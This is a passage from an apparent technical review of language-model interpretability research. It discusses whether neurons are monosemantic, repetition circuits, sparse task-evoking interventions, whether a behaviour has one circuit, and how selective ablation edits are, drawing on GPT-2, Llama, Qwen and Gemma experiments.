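The trace through Llama relied on neurons with understandable descriptions. Many researchers had assumed that such neurons are the exception, because a typical neuron seemed to respond to several unrelated things (polysemanticity). Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. He mainly argues that researchers misread the best-known examples. One neuron in an early image model became famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata found that cat faces and car fronts share a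 pointed, V-shaped contour, that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes reduce its activation.

He calls the general pattern recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one concept and extends to related ones during training. For example, a language neuron responds first to "iy", then to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" might well conclude that the neuron combines unrelated things.

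In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main function. He also returned to GPT-2 XL, where a 2023 OpenAI project he worked on had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Sampling error for 500 neurons is only about 4 percentage points either way, so the dispute is mostly about what counts as one meaning.

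Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines this too loosely and that several of its examples still combine different concepts. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of a neuron, which might do something quite different in combination with others. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the essay an important update but points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. For example, the first comes from GPT-2 XL and the second from a much newer model.

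The essay's *Lion King* example also includes an intervention. Yavuz recounts that Goodfire gave Qwen3-32B a riddle about the Pride Lands whose answer is "Scar". Removing 18 "Lion King" neurons, found in a traced attribution graph, reduced the probability of "Scar" to 0.24, and the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability at 0.91. The write-up does not report what value replaced the neurons' activations or why the group had 18 members. This gap led Yavuz to test subsets of similar groups in smaller models.

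The result makes it likely that the 18 neurons affect the answer, but the label "Lion King" is not enough to explain the mistake. A model that had lost its information about the film would have no reason to answer "Simba", another of its characters. The mistake looks more like the one that neuron 8079 produced in Llama, where the model stopped at the intermediate step. To explain it, we would need to know which later components read the 18 neurons and what they do with that input. So even if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main meaning, this mainly makes it easier to identify what activates a neuron, which is only the first part of a trace.

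### Two approaches to repetition

Studies of repetition show how much the later parts of a trace can add. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui first collected 1,000 texts from each of four language models, all texts in which the model had begun to repeat itself. They compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition started with its average over the next 30, and called the neurons with the largest increase repetition neurons. In all four models, the last layer contained more of these neurons than any other layer, with a smaller cluster in the middle layers.

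A neuron whose activation increases in this way may be responding to repetition without causing it. To test this, Hiraoka and Inui zeroed the neurons on 100 new looping texts per model. The number of texts with repetition fell by up to 25%, more than when they zeroed random neurons. They also added 1 to the neurons' activations in texts without repetition, which made repetition more common. Doing the same to random neurons often had a similar but weaker effect, so some of the increase may come simply from disturbing the model.

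In a typical case from the second experiment, the model finished its sentence and then copied text from before the edit, which suggests that the neurons may have made it more inclined to copy. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the neurons in the middle layers detect repetition and those in the last layer carry it out. To look for a connection with the attention heads that copy earlier text, they checked whether the neurons and heads were in the same layers. The layers partly coincided in the Gemma model but did not align strongly in the Pythia and Llama models. Being in the same layer is only a hint of a connection, and the study did not trace one.

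In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), Yona, Shumailov and colleagues traced a circuit involved in nearly the opposite failure. When a user asks a model to repeat one word many times, the model may break off and produce unrelated text. They connected this to attention sinks, the disproportionate attention that language models give to the first token of a text. Models need these sinks to write fluently. They identified the circuit that creates the sink and showed that long repetitions disrupt it.

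Because of how attention works, later components of a model can process a repeated word as if it were the first word of the text. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from the positions it reads. At the first position, there is only one vector to average. After a long run of the same word, nearly all the vectors in the first layer are identical, so whatever the weights, their average is almost the same as it would be if the word appeared alone at the first position.

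If this explanation is right, other inputs that disrupt the same circuit should cause the same failure. Yona and colleagues found such inputs, including some without repetition. They also corrected the failure with a targeted change that did not harm the model's general performance. A ranking of neurons by activation could not have predicted the new inputs, because it does not show what the neurons respond to in the rest of the network.

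Neither study shows that repetition in general has one circuit. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compares repetition that follows ordinary text with repetition induced by examples in the prompt, and finds that different mechanisms can produce the same visible behaviour. Attention heads also contribute differently to the first few repetitions than to later ones. Researchers who trace a circuit therefore have to specify which kind of repetition it explains.

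### Evoking a task with a few units

Small edits can also start a complex behaviour. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for edits that make a model carry out a task without being told what the task is. Normally, a model might see ten English-French word pairs and then translate an eleventh word. Their method tries to produce the translation from the English word alone by adding fixed amounts to a few activations. These activations are coordinates of the attention heads' outputs, not neurons in the sense used in this report.

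The method measures how much each unit's average activation differs between prompts with ten examples and prompts with none. It multiplies this difference by a gradient that estimates the unit's effect on the correct answer, and selects the units with the largest products. An optimiser then repeatedly revises which units to change and by how much, to make the correct answers more likely.

This second stage is needed because the first estimates can be misleading. In Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers tested units sampled from the 16 that were predicted to help most with translation into French, and some of them lowered the correct answer's logit. The best strength for one unit also depended on how they changed another. After optimisation, changing 1 to 64 units, less than 0.1% of those available, was usually enough to evoke the task, across 12 tasks and three models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama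 families. The edits often worked as well as giving the model ten examples.

Such an edit may not reveal how the model normally performs the task. The method offers some protection against finding an artificial route. It sets each change to a multiple of the natural difference between prompts with and without examples, so the edit cannot use a unit whose average activation is the same in both. But the difference may be unrelated to the task. Prompts with ten examples are also much longer, and some units may respond to length. The optimiser can then enlarge a small difference, and it keeps whatever makes the correct answers more probable, whether or not examples raise that probability in the same way.

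A more direct check would be to give the model its ten examples, set the selected units back to the values they take without examples, and see whether the model can still do the task. If performance falls, the examples probably work at least partly through those units. If it doesn't, the units may be irrelevant, or the model may have compensated for the reset. Telling these apart would require tracing what the units receive from the examples and which later components use their output.

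## Whether a behaviour has only one circuit in one model

A traced circuit can account for a behaviour without being the only one in the model that could. To show that a circuit is unique, researchers would have to rule out every alternative. Instead, they usually remove components until they can remove no more without losing the effect. This leaves a minimal set, which produces the effect and contains no smaller set that does. A model can contain many minimal sets for the same behaviour.

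Suppose patching any one of twelve neurons lowers the logit margin by 1.2, and these effects add up. The answer flips once the total exceeds the original margin.

| Original margin | Neurons needed | Number of minimal sets | Overlap between minimal sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | None |
| 4 | 4 | 495 | Some pairs share no neuron |
| 8 | 7 | 792 | Every pair shares at least two |
| 14 | 12 | 1 | There is only one set |
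| 15 | The answer never flips | 0 | |

Every row uses the same twelve neurons. At a margin of 4, any four of them flip the answer, so three separate groups of four could each do it. At a margin of 8, seven are needed, and any two groups of seven must overlap. Still, no single neuron is indispensable, because the other eleven always include seven that are enough. The group looks like a single unit only at a margin of 14.

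Two separate sets of neurons that each stop a behaviour when switched off may belong to the same circuit. Switching off the boiler cools a heated room, and so does draining the radiators, but both are parts of one heating system. To show that the room has two systems, we would have to show that each can keep it warm alone. In a model, this means switching off everything outside a proposed circuit and checking whether the behaviour remains.

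### Every subset of twelve neurons

In the experiment on two-step questions, patching twelve neurons made small models answer with the intermediate name ("Simba" instead of "Scar"). Yavuz measured how many of these neurons are needed. Twelve neurons have $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, few enough to test them all on each question. An early version of the analysis checked minimality by leaving out one neuron at a time. That check can miss a smaller subset that works when two neurons offset each other, because leaving out either one spoils the effect but leaving out both does not. Yavuz later required that no smaller subset work for this reason.

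| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which all twelve neurons flip the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest flipping set, median and range | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped questions with two flipping sets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Median effect on the original question, as a share of the margin | 152% | 189% | 182% |
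| Median effect of the same neurons on other questions | 18% | 9% | 11% |

On 8 of the 28 flipped questions, editing a single neuron was enough. A researcher who had tried only that neuron could have reported a striking single-neuron edit without knowing whether other neurons would also have worked.

The worked example is a fair approximation of these results. The sum of the neurons' separate effects predicted the effects of the subsets well (R² between 0.84 and 0.90), although the actual effects were typically only about 80% of the predicted ones. The margin also seems to matter, as in the example. Separate flipping sets existed for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen3, and so treats this finding as exploratory. Many of the questions also recur across the three models, so the 28 cases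 are not independent.

The margin may also explain part of the difference between the model families. Of the seven questions that all three models could answer, one had separate flipping sets in Qwen3, four in Llama and five in Gemma, but Qwen3 also had the largest margins. We therefore can't conclude that Qwen3's circuits are less redundant.

When Yavuz rephrased a question, the subsets' ranking by effect barely changed, but the neurons had little effect on other two-step questions (last row of the table). So these neurons act on particular questions and are not a general mechanism for moving from the first step to the second.

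Overlapping sets don't establish uniqueness either. In nine of the more confident cases, every pair of flipping sets shared at least one neuron, but Yavuz searched only among twelve candidates, chosen mostly for their individual effects. Neurons outside the twelve might have provided an alternative. The evidence for separate sets is also tentative, because Yavuz identified them from the margin and did not generate answers with them. The four small sets that Yavuz checked by generation on the *Lion King* question in Qwen3 all contained the same two neurons. The counts are best read as pilot results, because there were at most eleven questions per model and rounding errors of up to half a logit.

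### Exhaustive search in toy networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of missing candidates by studying networks small enough to search completely. They trained MLPs on logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They searched for explanations in two ways. In one, they listed the network's possible circuits, kept those that computed XOR without error, and looked for logic gates that matched the neurons' activations. In the other, they started from a candidate algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like its variables under interchange interventions. Both searches found multiple explanations. Many circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly, and one circuit could have several valid interpretations. More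 than one algorithm passed every interchange test, and the same algorithm could pass with several different groups of neurons.

One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a network has inputs $A$ and $B$. One hidden neuron is 1 only when $A$ is on and $B$ is off, another is 1 only when $B$ is on and $A$ is off, and the output neuron adds the two. We could interpret the output neuron as an OR gate or as another XOR gate, because these gates differ only when both hidden neurons are 1, which no input causes. A researcher could force both to 1, but the output would then be 2, which never occurs in normal use, and the researcher would have to decide how to interpret it.

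XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has to be right in only four cases. A language model receives far more varied inputs, which could rule out many alternative explanations, but it also has vastly more components that those alternatives could involve. The toy networks therefore show that the usual tests do not guarantee a unique explanation, but not how often large models have more than one.

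### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in the smallest GPT-2, mainly using the Mary and John sentences, a task known as indirect object identification (IOI). The model passes if it gives the correct name a higher score than the other name. Each circuit is a subset of about 32,500 connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which are much coarser units than neurons.

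Chen and colleagues used an optimiser to learn which connections to keep. It favoured circuits that used few connections, answered correctly by themselves, and left the rest of the model unable to do the task when removed. In these tests, every connection outside the circuit contributed zero. They call a circuit that works under this condition a "sheaf". After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

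| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 connections found in either one, an overlap of 4.1%. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points found circuits that overlapped by 18.5%. With the penalty, the overlap on eight other tasks, mostly about grammar, was between 5.1% and 11.0%. The two circuits differ mainly in their connections, since they share 64.2% of the heads and blocks found in either one. But each circuit uses about 70% of all the heads and blocks, so a large overlap in these was to be expected.

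When the researchers ran the search twenty times on IOI, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all twenty. A similar search in another small model, Pythia-160M, found 39 shared connections out of 11,470, although those circuits were only about 80% accurate.

Chen and colleagues argue that these alternative circuits are all present and active in the undamaged model, so they are not a case of self-repair. On this view, a search finds one of many ways to account for the task, and calling the result *the* mechanism is a mistake.

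The shared connections are few but important. Twenty random selections of this size would almost certainly have none in common, and with only the 11 shared connections, the model answered more than 90% of the prompts correctly. The researchers tried every smaller combination of the 11 and found a circuit of three connections that was 86.7% accurate. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to attention head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output.

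Removing these three connections from the earlier circuits cut average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing. The full model, however, can do the task without the route they form. Removing any one of the connections breaks that route, but the full model's accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Since the first removal had already broken the route, this drop must come from something else that the connections carry.

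### Why so many combinations can work

Chen and colleagues explain the alternatives with an argument about sums. If each connection $e$ adds a roughly fixed amount $s_e$ to the model's outputs, the effect of a circuit $C$ is

$$S(C) = \sum_{e \in C} s_e$$

There are far more possible circuits than meaningfully different totals, so some circuits must have almost the same total. If the margin is larger than the difference between their totals, these circuits also give the same answers.

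For example, there are about 848 million ways to choose 10 connections from 40. If each connection adds between −1 and 1 to a single margin, every total lies between −10 and 10. Rounding to the nearest 0.01 leaves only 2,001 possible totals, so on average more than 420,000 circuits share each rounded total. A large enough group of circuits with the same rounded total must include two that have few connections in common.

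The general condition compares the number of circuits with the number of distinguishable results. For circuits of $k$ connections chosen from $E$, where each connection changes any of $D$ measured outputs by at most $B$ and we ignore differences smaller than $\delta$, two circuits must coincide if

$$\binom{E}{k} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2kB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^D$$

This condition becomes much harder to meet as a test adds prompts, because each prompt adds at least one output and so increases the exponent $D$. In the example, a second margin leaves about 210 circuits per combination of totals. With a third, there are more combinations than circuits, so the argument no longer guarantees a match. Alternatives may still exist, but a varied set of prompts should exclude many that agree only by coincidence.

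The argument guarantees that two circuits have similar effects, but both could still give the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues address this by assuming that the circuits' outputs are close to those of the full model. They also assume that the effects of connections add together. Yavuz found that this was approximately true for twelve neurons, but it is a much stronger assumption for a circuit that leaves out 97% of the model's connections. The argument makes low-overlap circuits plausible, but the evidence that they exist in GPT-2 comes from the searches.

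### Does the model use the circuits that a search finds?

Every connection in these circuits exists in the unedited model, but it may do something different there. When everything else contributes zero, the remaining components receive inputs they would never receive in a normal run, and the optimiser can select whatever combination produces the right name under those conditions. Like the idle neuron in the miniature model, such a circuit could be sufficient for the answer without being how the model normally produces it.

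The three-connection circuit is a likely example. An attention head decides which positions to read by comparing two signals, called queries and keys. In this circuit, neither signal receives any input, so the head reads all positions equally. Its output is an average over the whole prompt, in which the giver's name appears twice and the correct answer once. The circuit could therefore succeed just by lowering the score of the more frequent name. This fits with Wang and colleagues' 2022 finding that this head lowers the scores of the names it reads. In the intact model, however, the head does not have to read every position equally.

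Removing circuit A leaves more than 92% of circuit B's connections in place, yet the model can no longer do the task. If the two were independent mechanisms, B should still work. Either the 96 shared connections include some that B cannot do without, or the many other connections still present interfere with B. The optimiser also favoured circuits whose removal disables the model, a criterion that favours including shared bottlenecks in every solution.

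Chen and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment with three other search methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, and its results depended on the arbitrary order in which it examined the heads in a layer. EAP ranks connections by attribution scores, and its circuits changed when only the names in the prompts were altered. Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep, much like their main method. For ACDC and Edge Pruning, they also compared a looser condition with a stricter one, and the stricter one produced more agreement between circuits.

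| Method and condition | Average connections per circuit | Common to all runs | Found in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, removed connections carry zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |
| ACDC, removed connections carry values from altered prompts | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| Edge Pruning, judged on the task alone | 320 | 35 | 644 |
| Edge Pruning, judged on the model's full output | 499 | 226 | 787 |

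With ACDC, the common connections made up 14% of the average circuit when removed connections were set to zero, and 49% when they were set to more realistic values. With Edge Pruning, the share rose from 11% to 45% when the circuit had to reproduce the scores of all next tokens, not just choose the correct name. So a good part of the difference between the circuits depends on how much a circuit has to get right.

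Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the Edge Pruning circuits look more alike than they are, because matching the full output forces the search to keep connections unrelated to the task. The ACDC comparison is harder to explain this way, because only the replacement values differ. Even so, about half of the average circuit varied between runs under the stricter conditions, so zero ablation can't fully explain the variation.

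### Several mechanisms under one task name

A model might also use different circuits for different examples. IOI prompts come in two word orders. In the ABBA order, the correct name comes first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the BABA order, it comes second.

Chen and colleagues used this division to retest the three-connection core. With all three connections excluded, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80% on the mixed task, but when they searched on each word order separately, they found sparse circuits that worked well. They conclude that the core looks indispensable only if we treat IOI as a single task.

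This test is flawed because each circuit can succeed without identifying who is giving something to whom. The ABBA circuit can always output the first name, and the BABA circuit can always output the second. The separate circuits could therefore avoid the core because their tasks are easier, not because GPT-2 uses a different mechanism for each word order.

Rai, Geva and Yao (*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, 2026) tested more directly whether variants of a task share a mechanism. They first showed that a circuit search can merge two mechanisms without any sign of it in the score. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found one circuit for addition and another for prompts that list which object is in which box and ask the model to name the object in one box. They then ran the search on an equal mixture of both tasks.

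| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| The mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each specialised circuit fails on the other task, while the mixed circuit does well on both. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's connections come from one or both of the specialised circuits. A circuit with a high score can therefore be two mechanisms that a researcher has mistaken for one. The merger does not always happen, since with a cruder way of ranking connections, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes.

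Rai and colleagues then made 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of names. They compared variants in pairs, checking whether a circuit found on one variant worked about as well on the other as that variant's own circuit. They counted a transfer as failed only when the shortfall was larger than they would expect from the choice of test prompts. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

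The best evidence that two circuits are separate mechanisms is that each fails on the other's prompts. This happened in all three models when the researchers replaced names with labels such as "Person X". In Llama, it also happened between questions about the first and the last of eight boxes. On last-box questions, the first-box circuit scored 0.52 and the native circuit scored 0.91. On first-box questions, the last-box circuit scored 0.79 and the native circuit scored 0.97. Some other cases only just passed the threshold, but chance is unlikely to explain a result that recurs in three models.

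The two word orders, ABBA and BABA, are not among the seven pairs. In GPT-2, the BABA circuit scored 0.55 on ABBA prompts, close to the ABBA circuit's own 0.59. The ABBA circuit scored only 0.52 on BABA prompts, compared with 0.85 for the BABA circuit. The BABA circuit covers both word orders about as well as the specialised circuits do, which gives little support to the idea that GPT-2 has a separate mechanism for each.

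The circuit search may also have caused some of the failed transfers. The threshold accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. Circuits found on two halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58 on average. In GPT-2, the BABA circuit scored 0.85 on a mixture of both word orders, and the circuit found on that mixture scored only 0.73. The circuits for the seven pairs that failed in both directions still overlapped by 0.30 to 0.48, while random circuits of the same size would overlap by about 0.03. Separate mechanisms for variants of one task can therefore share many parts.

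Rai and colleagues looked for such divisions without knowing the variants in advance, by grouping prompts according to which connections seemed to matter for each one. The grouping separated the two variants in all seven pairs that had failed in both directions. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups, so the method detects clear differences better than subtle ones.

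### The version of uniqueness that survives

An unedited model carries out one definite computation on any given prompt, and a complete record of its activations would describe it. But that computation may have more than one good short description. The experiments in GPT-2 show that it does, if a good description is any sparse circuit that chooses the right name when the rest of the model is set to zero. They leave open the narrower claim that one circuit best accounts for a specified kind of prompt when it has to match the model's full output and its responses to interventions.

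Researchers can narrow the choice further with prompts on which two circuits should give different answers. One of Rai and colleagues' variants could test the three-connection circuit this way. In it, Mary is talking on the phone before John gives away the drink. Both names now appear twice, so a rule based on frequency can't distinguish them. GPT-2 answered 68.4% of these prompts correctly, compared with about 99% of the ordinary ones. The intact model therefore seems to use more than frequency, although the drop suggests that it also uses repetition. If the three-connection circuit only compares frequencies, its accuracy on these prompts should fall to about 50%.

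How far to take this process depends on the explanation's purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that one could accept any explanation that predicts the model's behaviour or lets someone control it, in which case several can be equally good. Claiming that two models do or do not share a circuit requires more than prediction or control, because repeated searches can disagree even within one model, as they did for Gemma's loops.

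## Whether an edit is selective for the behaviour

A component can be essential to one behaviour and still serve many others. Selectivity, which some papers call specificity, is the degree to which an edit changes the target behaviour and leaves other behaviours alone. It involves three separate questions:

- Does the edit change the target more than the same edit to randomly chosen neurons?
- Does it leave other behaviours intact?
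- Does it work on every instance of the target?

Suppose an edit makes a model answer 90% of questions about capital cities wrong, while edits to random neurons make it answer 5% wrong. The choice of neurons matters, as it did for the three neurons in Gemma's E4B. But if the edit also makes the model get 90% of sums wrong, the neurons may be important for everything. If the edit affects only European capitals, it has not changed whatever the model uses for capitals in general.

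The last problem concerns consistency, or how often the same components recur across examples of one task. If each example depends on different neurons, editing a few of them can't affect the whole task.

### Why one neuron may serve several functions

Elhage and colleagues observed in 2022 that neural networks represent more features (properties of the input) than they have dimensions. This is called superposition. For example, suppose a layer has only two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, but has to represent whether a text mentions Paris, is in French, or is about tennis. It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

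$$f_{\text{Paris}} = (1, 0) \qquad f_{\text{French}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right) \qquad f_{\text{tennis}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

Later layers can read a feature by taking the dot product of the two activations with that feature's direction. When the text mentions only Paris, the reading for Paris is 1 and the readings for the other two features are −0.5, which later layers can treat as absent. When two features occur together, their readings fall to 0.5, and when all three do, every reading is 0. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

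The table gives the readings for Paris, French and tennis, in that order, before and after zeroing a neuron.

| Feature present | No edit | First neuron zeroed | Second neuron zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| French | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0.75, −0.75 | −0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Tennis | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, −0.75, 0.75 | −0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |

Zeroing the first neuron erases Paris but also weakens French and tennis. A researcher who only checked whether the model could still recognise French would miss the weakening, because a reading of 0.75 is still easy to recognise. Zeroing the second neuron leaves Paris intact but makes French and tennis impossible to tell apart.

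Researchers disagree about how common it is for neurons in large models to serve several functions. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main meaning, many edits could be fairly selective, although a neuron's weaker functions may still matter when the edit is large.

### Two meanings of causal specificity

Philosophers of biology have asked a similar question about genes and other causes. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, connects specificity with two ideas. One is the ideal of a cause that has only one effect, which is close to selectivity as defined here. The other is what the philosopher David Lewis called influence, meaning that different changes to the cause lead to different changes in the effect. A radio's tuning dial has much more influence over what we hear than its power switch, because each position of the dial gives a different station, while the switch only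 determines whether we hear anything.

A neuron can be specific in one sense but not the other. A neuron that only switches one answer on or off has a single effect but little influence. Another neuron might determine which of fifty capitals the model names, but also affect the model's spelling.

In *Measuring causal specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues use information theory to measure a cause's influence, and show that this influence is not well defined without a probability for each state of the cause. If a neuron has four possible values that lead to four different answers, and all four are equally likely, it has 2 bits of influence. If one value occurs 97% of the time and the others 1% each, it has only 0.24 bits, although the neuron and its connections are the same. Yavuz's capital-city neurons resemble the second case, since their activations hardly changed between questions.

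We have to choose which variation to count. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* points out that Griffiths and colleagues count only variation that actually occurs, while the philosopher Marcel Weber counts biologically normal variation, and that the two choices give different estimates for the same cause. For a neuron, we could count its activations on the test prompts, its activations on all ordinary text, or any activation value a researcher could set. The last choice makes many neurons look much more influential than they are in the unedited model.

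Woodward also discusses stability, which is whether a causal relationship still holds when background conditions change. An edit that works only on European capitals, or only with one wording of the question, lacks stability even if it changes no other behaviour.

### Double dissociation

Researchers who study brain damage have long tested for selectivity by looking for a double dissociation. If a patient with an injury in one region can't produce speech but still understands it, the region may be selective for production, or production may simply be harder, so that any injury would affect it first. A double dissociation also requires a second patient, with a different injury, who can produce fluent speech but not understand it, because a difference in difficulty can't explain both patients' symptoms.

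The same problem occurs in language models. An edit that lowers the margin equally on two tasks can look selective if only one task had a small margin before the edit. A second edit that changes answers only on the other task would rule out this explanation for the pair of edits.

Even a double dissociation doesn't show that each component has only one function. In the two-neuron example, zeroing the first neuron erases Paris and leaves French recognisable, and zeroing the second does the reverse. Yet the first neuron also carries part of the signal for French.

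### Circuits for six tasks

Li and Subramani tested selectivity and consistency on a much larger scale. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the Mary and John sentences (IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and two sets of science exam questions, one easy and one hard. Their five models were Qwen3-4B and two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

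For each task, they took 1,000 examples and paired each with a slightly altered prompt that had a different answer. They scored the model's components on every example and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and once with individual neurons. They used two scoring methods, RelP and EAP-IG. EAP-IG averages the slope over five points between the altered prompt and the original.

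The task's circuit $S$ consists of the components that appear in at least half of the example circuits $C_i$. Reuse is the share of an average example circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If an example's circuit has 24 components and 18 of them are in the task circuit, its reuse is 0.75.

To measure whether the task circuit matters, Li and Subramani zeroed it and recorded the accuracy on 200 new examples. They compared this with zeroing a random set of components outside the circuit, matched in number and type:

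$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{random}} - \text{acc}_{\text{circuit}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{intact}}}$$

An intact accuracy of 80% that falls to 70% with the random set and 30% with the circuit gives a necessity of 0.5. (This is a stricter quantity than necessity in the sense used earlier, because it subtracts the damage that a random ablation would do.)

Finally, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task $A$ loses when the researchers zero the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap for task $A$ compares the effect of its own circuit with the average effect of the other five:

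$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

A large gap for one task could be misleading. Suppose there are two tasks, and zeroing circuit A lowers performance on task A by 60 points and on task B by 40, while zeroing circuit B lowers them by 20 and 0. The gap for task A is 60 − 20 = 40, which looks specific. But the gap for task B is 0 − 40 = −40, so the average is zero. Circuit A is more damaging to zero, and task A is more fragile. If these two effects are additive, averaging the gap over all tasks removes both, much as a double dissociation rules out a difference in difficulty as the explanation.

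Li and Subramani's results differ sharply between the two kinds of component:

| | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| The same gap with average activations instead of zeros | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

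The circuits of heads and blocks recur across examples but barely distinguish one task from another. The neuron circuits do distinguish tasks, though they cover only a small part of what matters on any given example. The last row shows that setting activations to zero doesn't explain this difference.

For Gemma, the lack of selectivity among heads and blocks is almost inevitable. The model has 26 MLP blocks, and each example's circuit contains 24 components. On addition under EAP-IG, an average of 23.7 of those components were MLP blocks. Any two circuits made up of 24 of the 26 blocks must share at least 22, and zeroing either one switches off nearly every MLP block in the model. Too few blocks are left over to form a random set of the same type, so the necessity scores for these circuits are also hard to interpret. But Gemma's small number of MLP blocks can't explain the whole result, because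 the Llama circuits contain many more attention heads and still have an average gap close to zero.

A reuse of 4% is low, but it still means that roughly a thousand neurons recur, because the top 10% amounts to at least 22,000 neurons per example. If the top neurons were random for each example, practically none would appear in half of the examples. Zeroing the recurring neurons does considerable damage, but most of the high-scoring neurons differ from one example to the next.

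The neuron circuits are also only relatively selective. In Gemma 2 2B, zeroing the neuron circuit for the colour questions or either set of science questions removed 55% to 72% of the model's accuracy on that task. Zeroing another task's circuit still removed 26% to 31%. An intervention can therefore have a clear specificity gap and still remove more than a quarter of the model's accuracy on other tasks.

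#### The exception of the Mary and John sentences

Zeroing the neuron circuit for IOI left the models' accuracy on IOI unchanged. This may be because attention heads do most of the computation in this task, but another experiment in Gemma 2 2B suggests that the important units may also differ between examples. Li and Subramani repeated their analysis with the units of sparse autoencoders. Zeroing the 256 units that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%. When they instead zeroed the highest-scoring units for each example, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less probable.

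They conclude that the recurring units represent the sentence template, while the units that select the right name vary from example to example. A search for components shared by all examples can therefore find what is constant about the prompts and miss what determines the answer.

The sparse autoencoder units had about the same specificity gap as neurons and only slightly higher reuse, although their circuits were about ten times smaller. This evidence comes from only one model, but it suggests that replacing neurons with units meant to have clearer meanings does not by itself produce circuits that are both consistent and selective.

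#### Disagreement between scoring methods

EAP-IG and RelP often selected different components for the same task. Their scores on the same example had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Their circuits had an overlap of 0.23 for heads and blocks and 0.16 for neurons, measured as the shared components divided by all components in either circuit. EAP-IG's own circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

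The choice of method therefore affected which heads and blocks were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. Both methods gave the same broad contrast between neurons and larger components, so that result is fairly secure, but the membership of any particular circuit is much less certain.

#### Reuse as a strength

Li and Subramani offer another interpretation of the shared components. Models may develop general routines during training and apply them to many tasks. If so, we shouldn't expect each task to have its own circuit. For instance, a routine for finding information in the prompt would be useful for both the IOI sentences and the colour questions, and reusing it could help a model handle new tasks.

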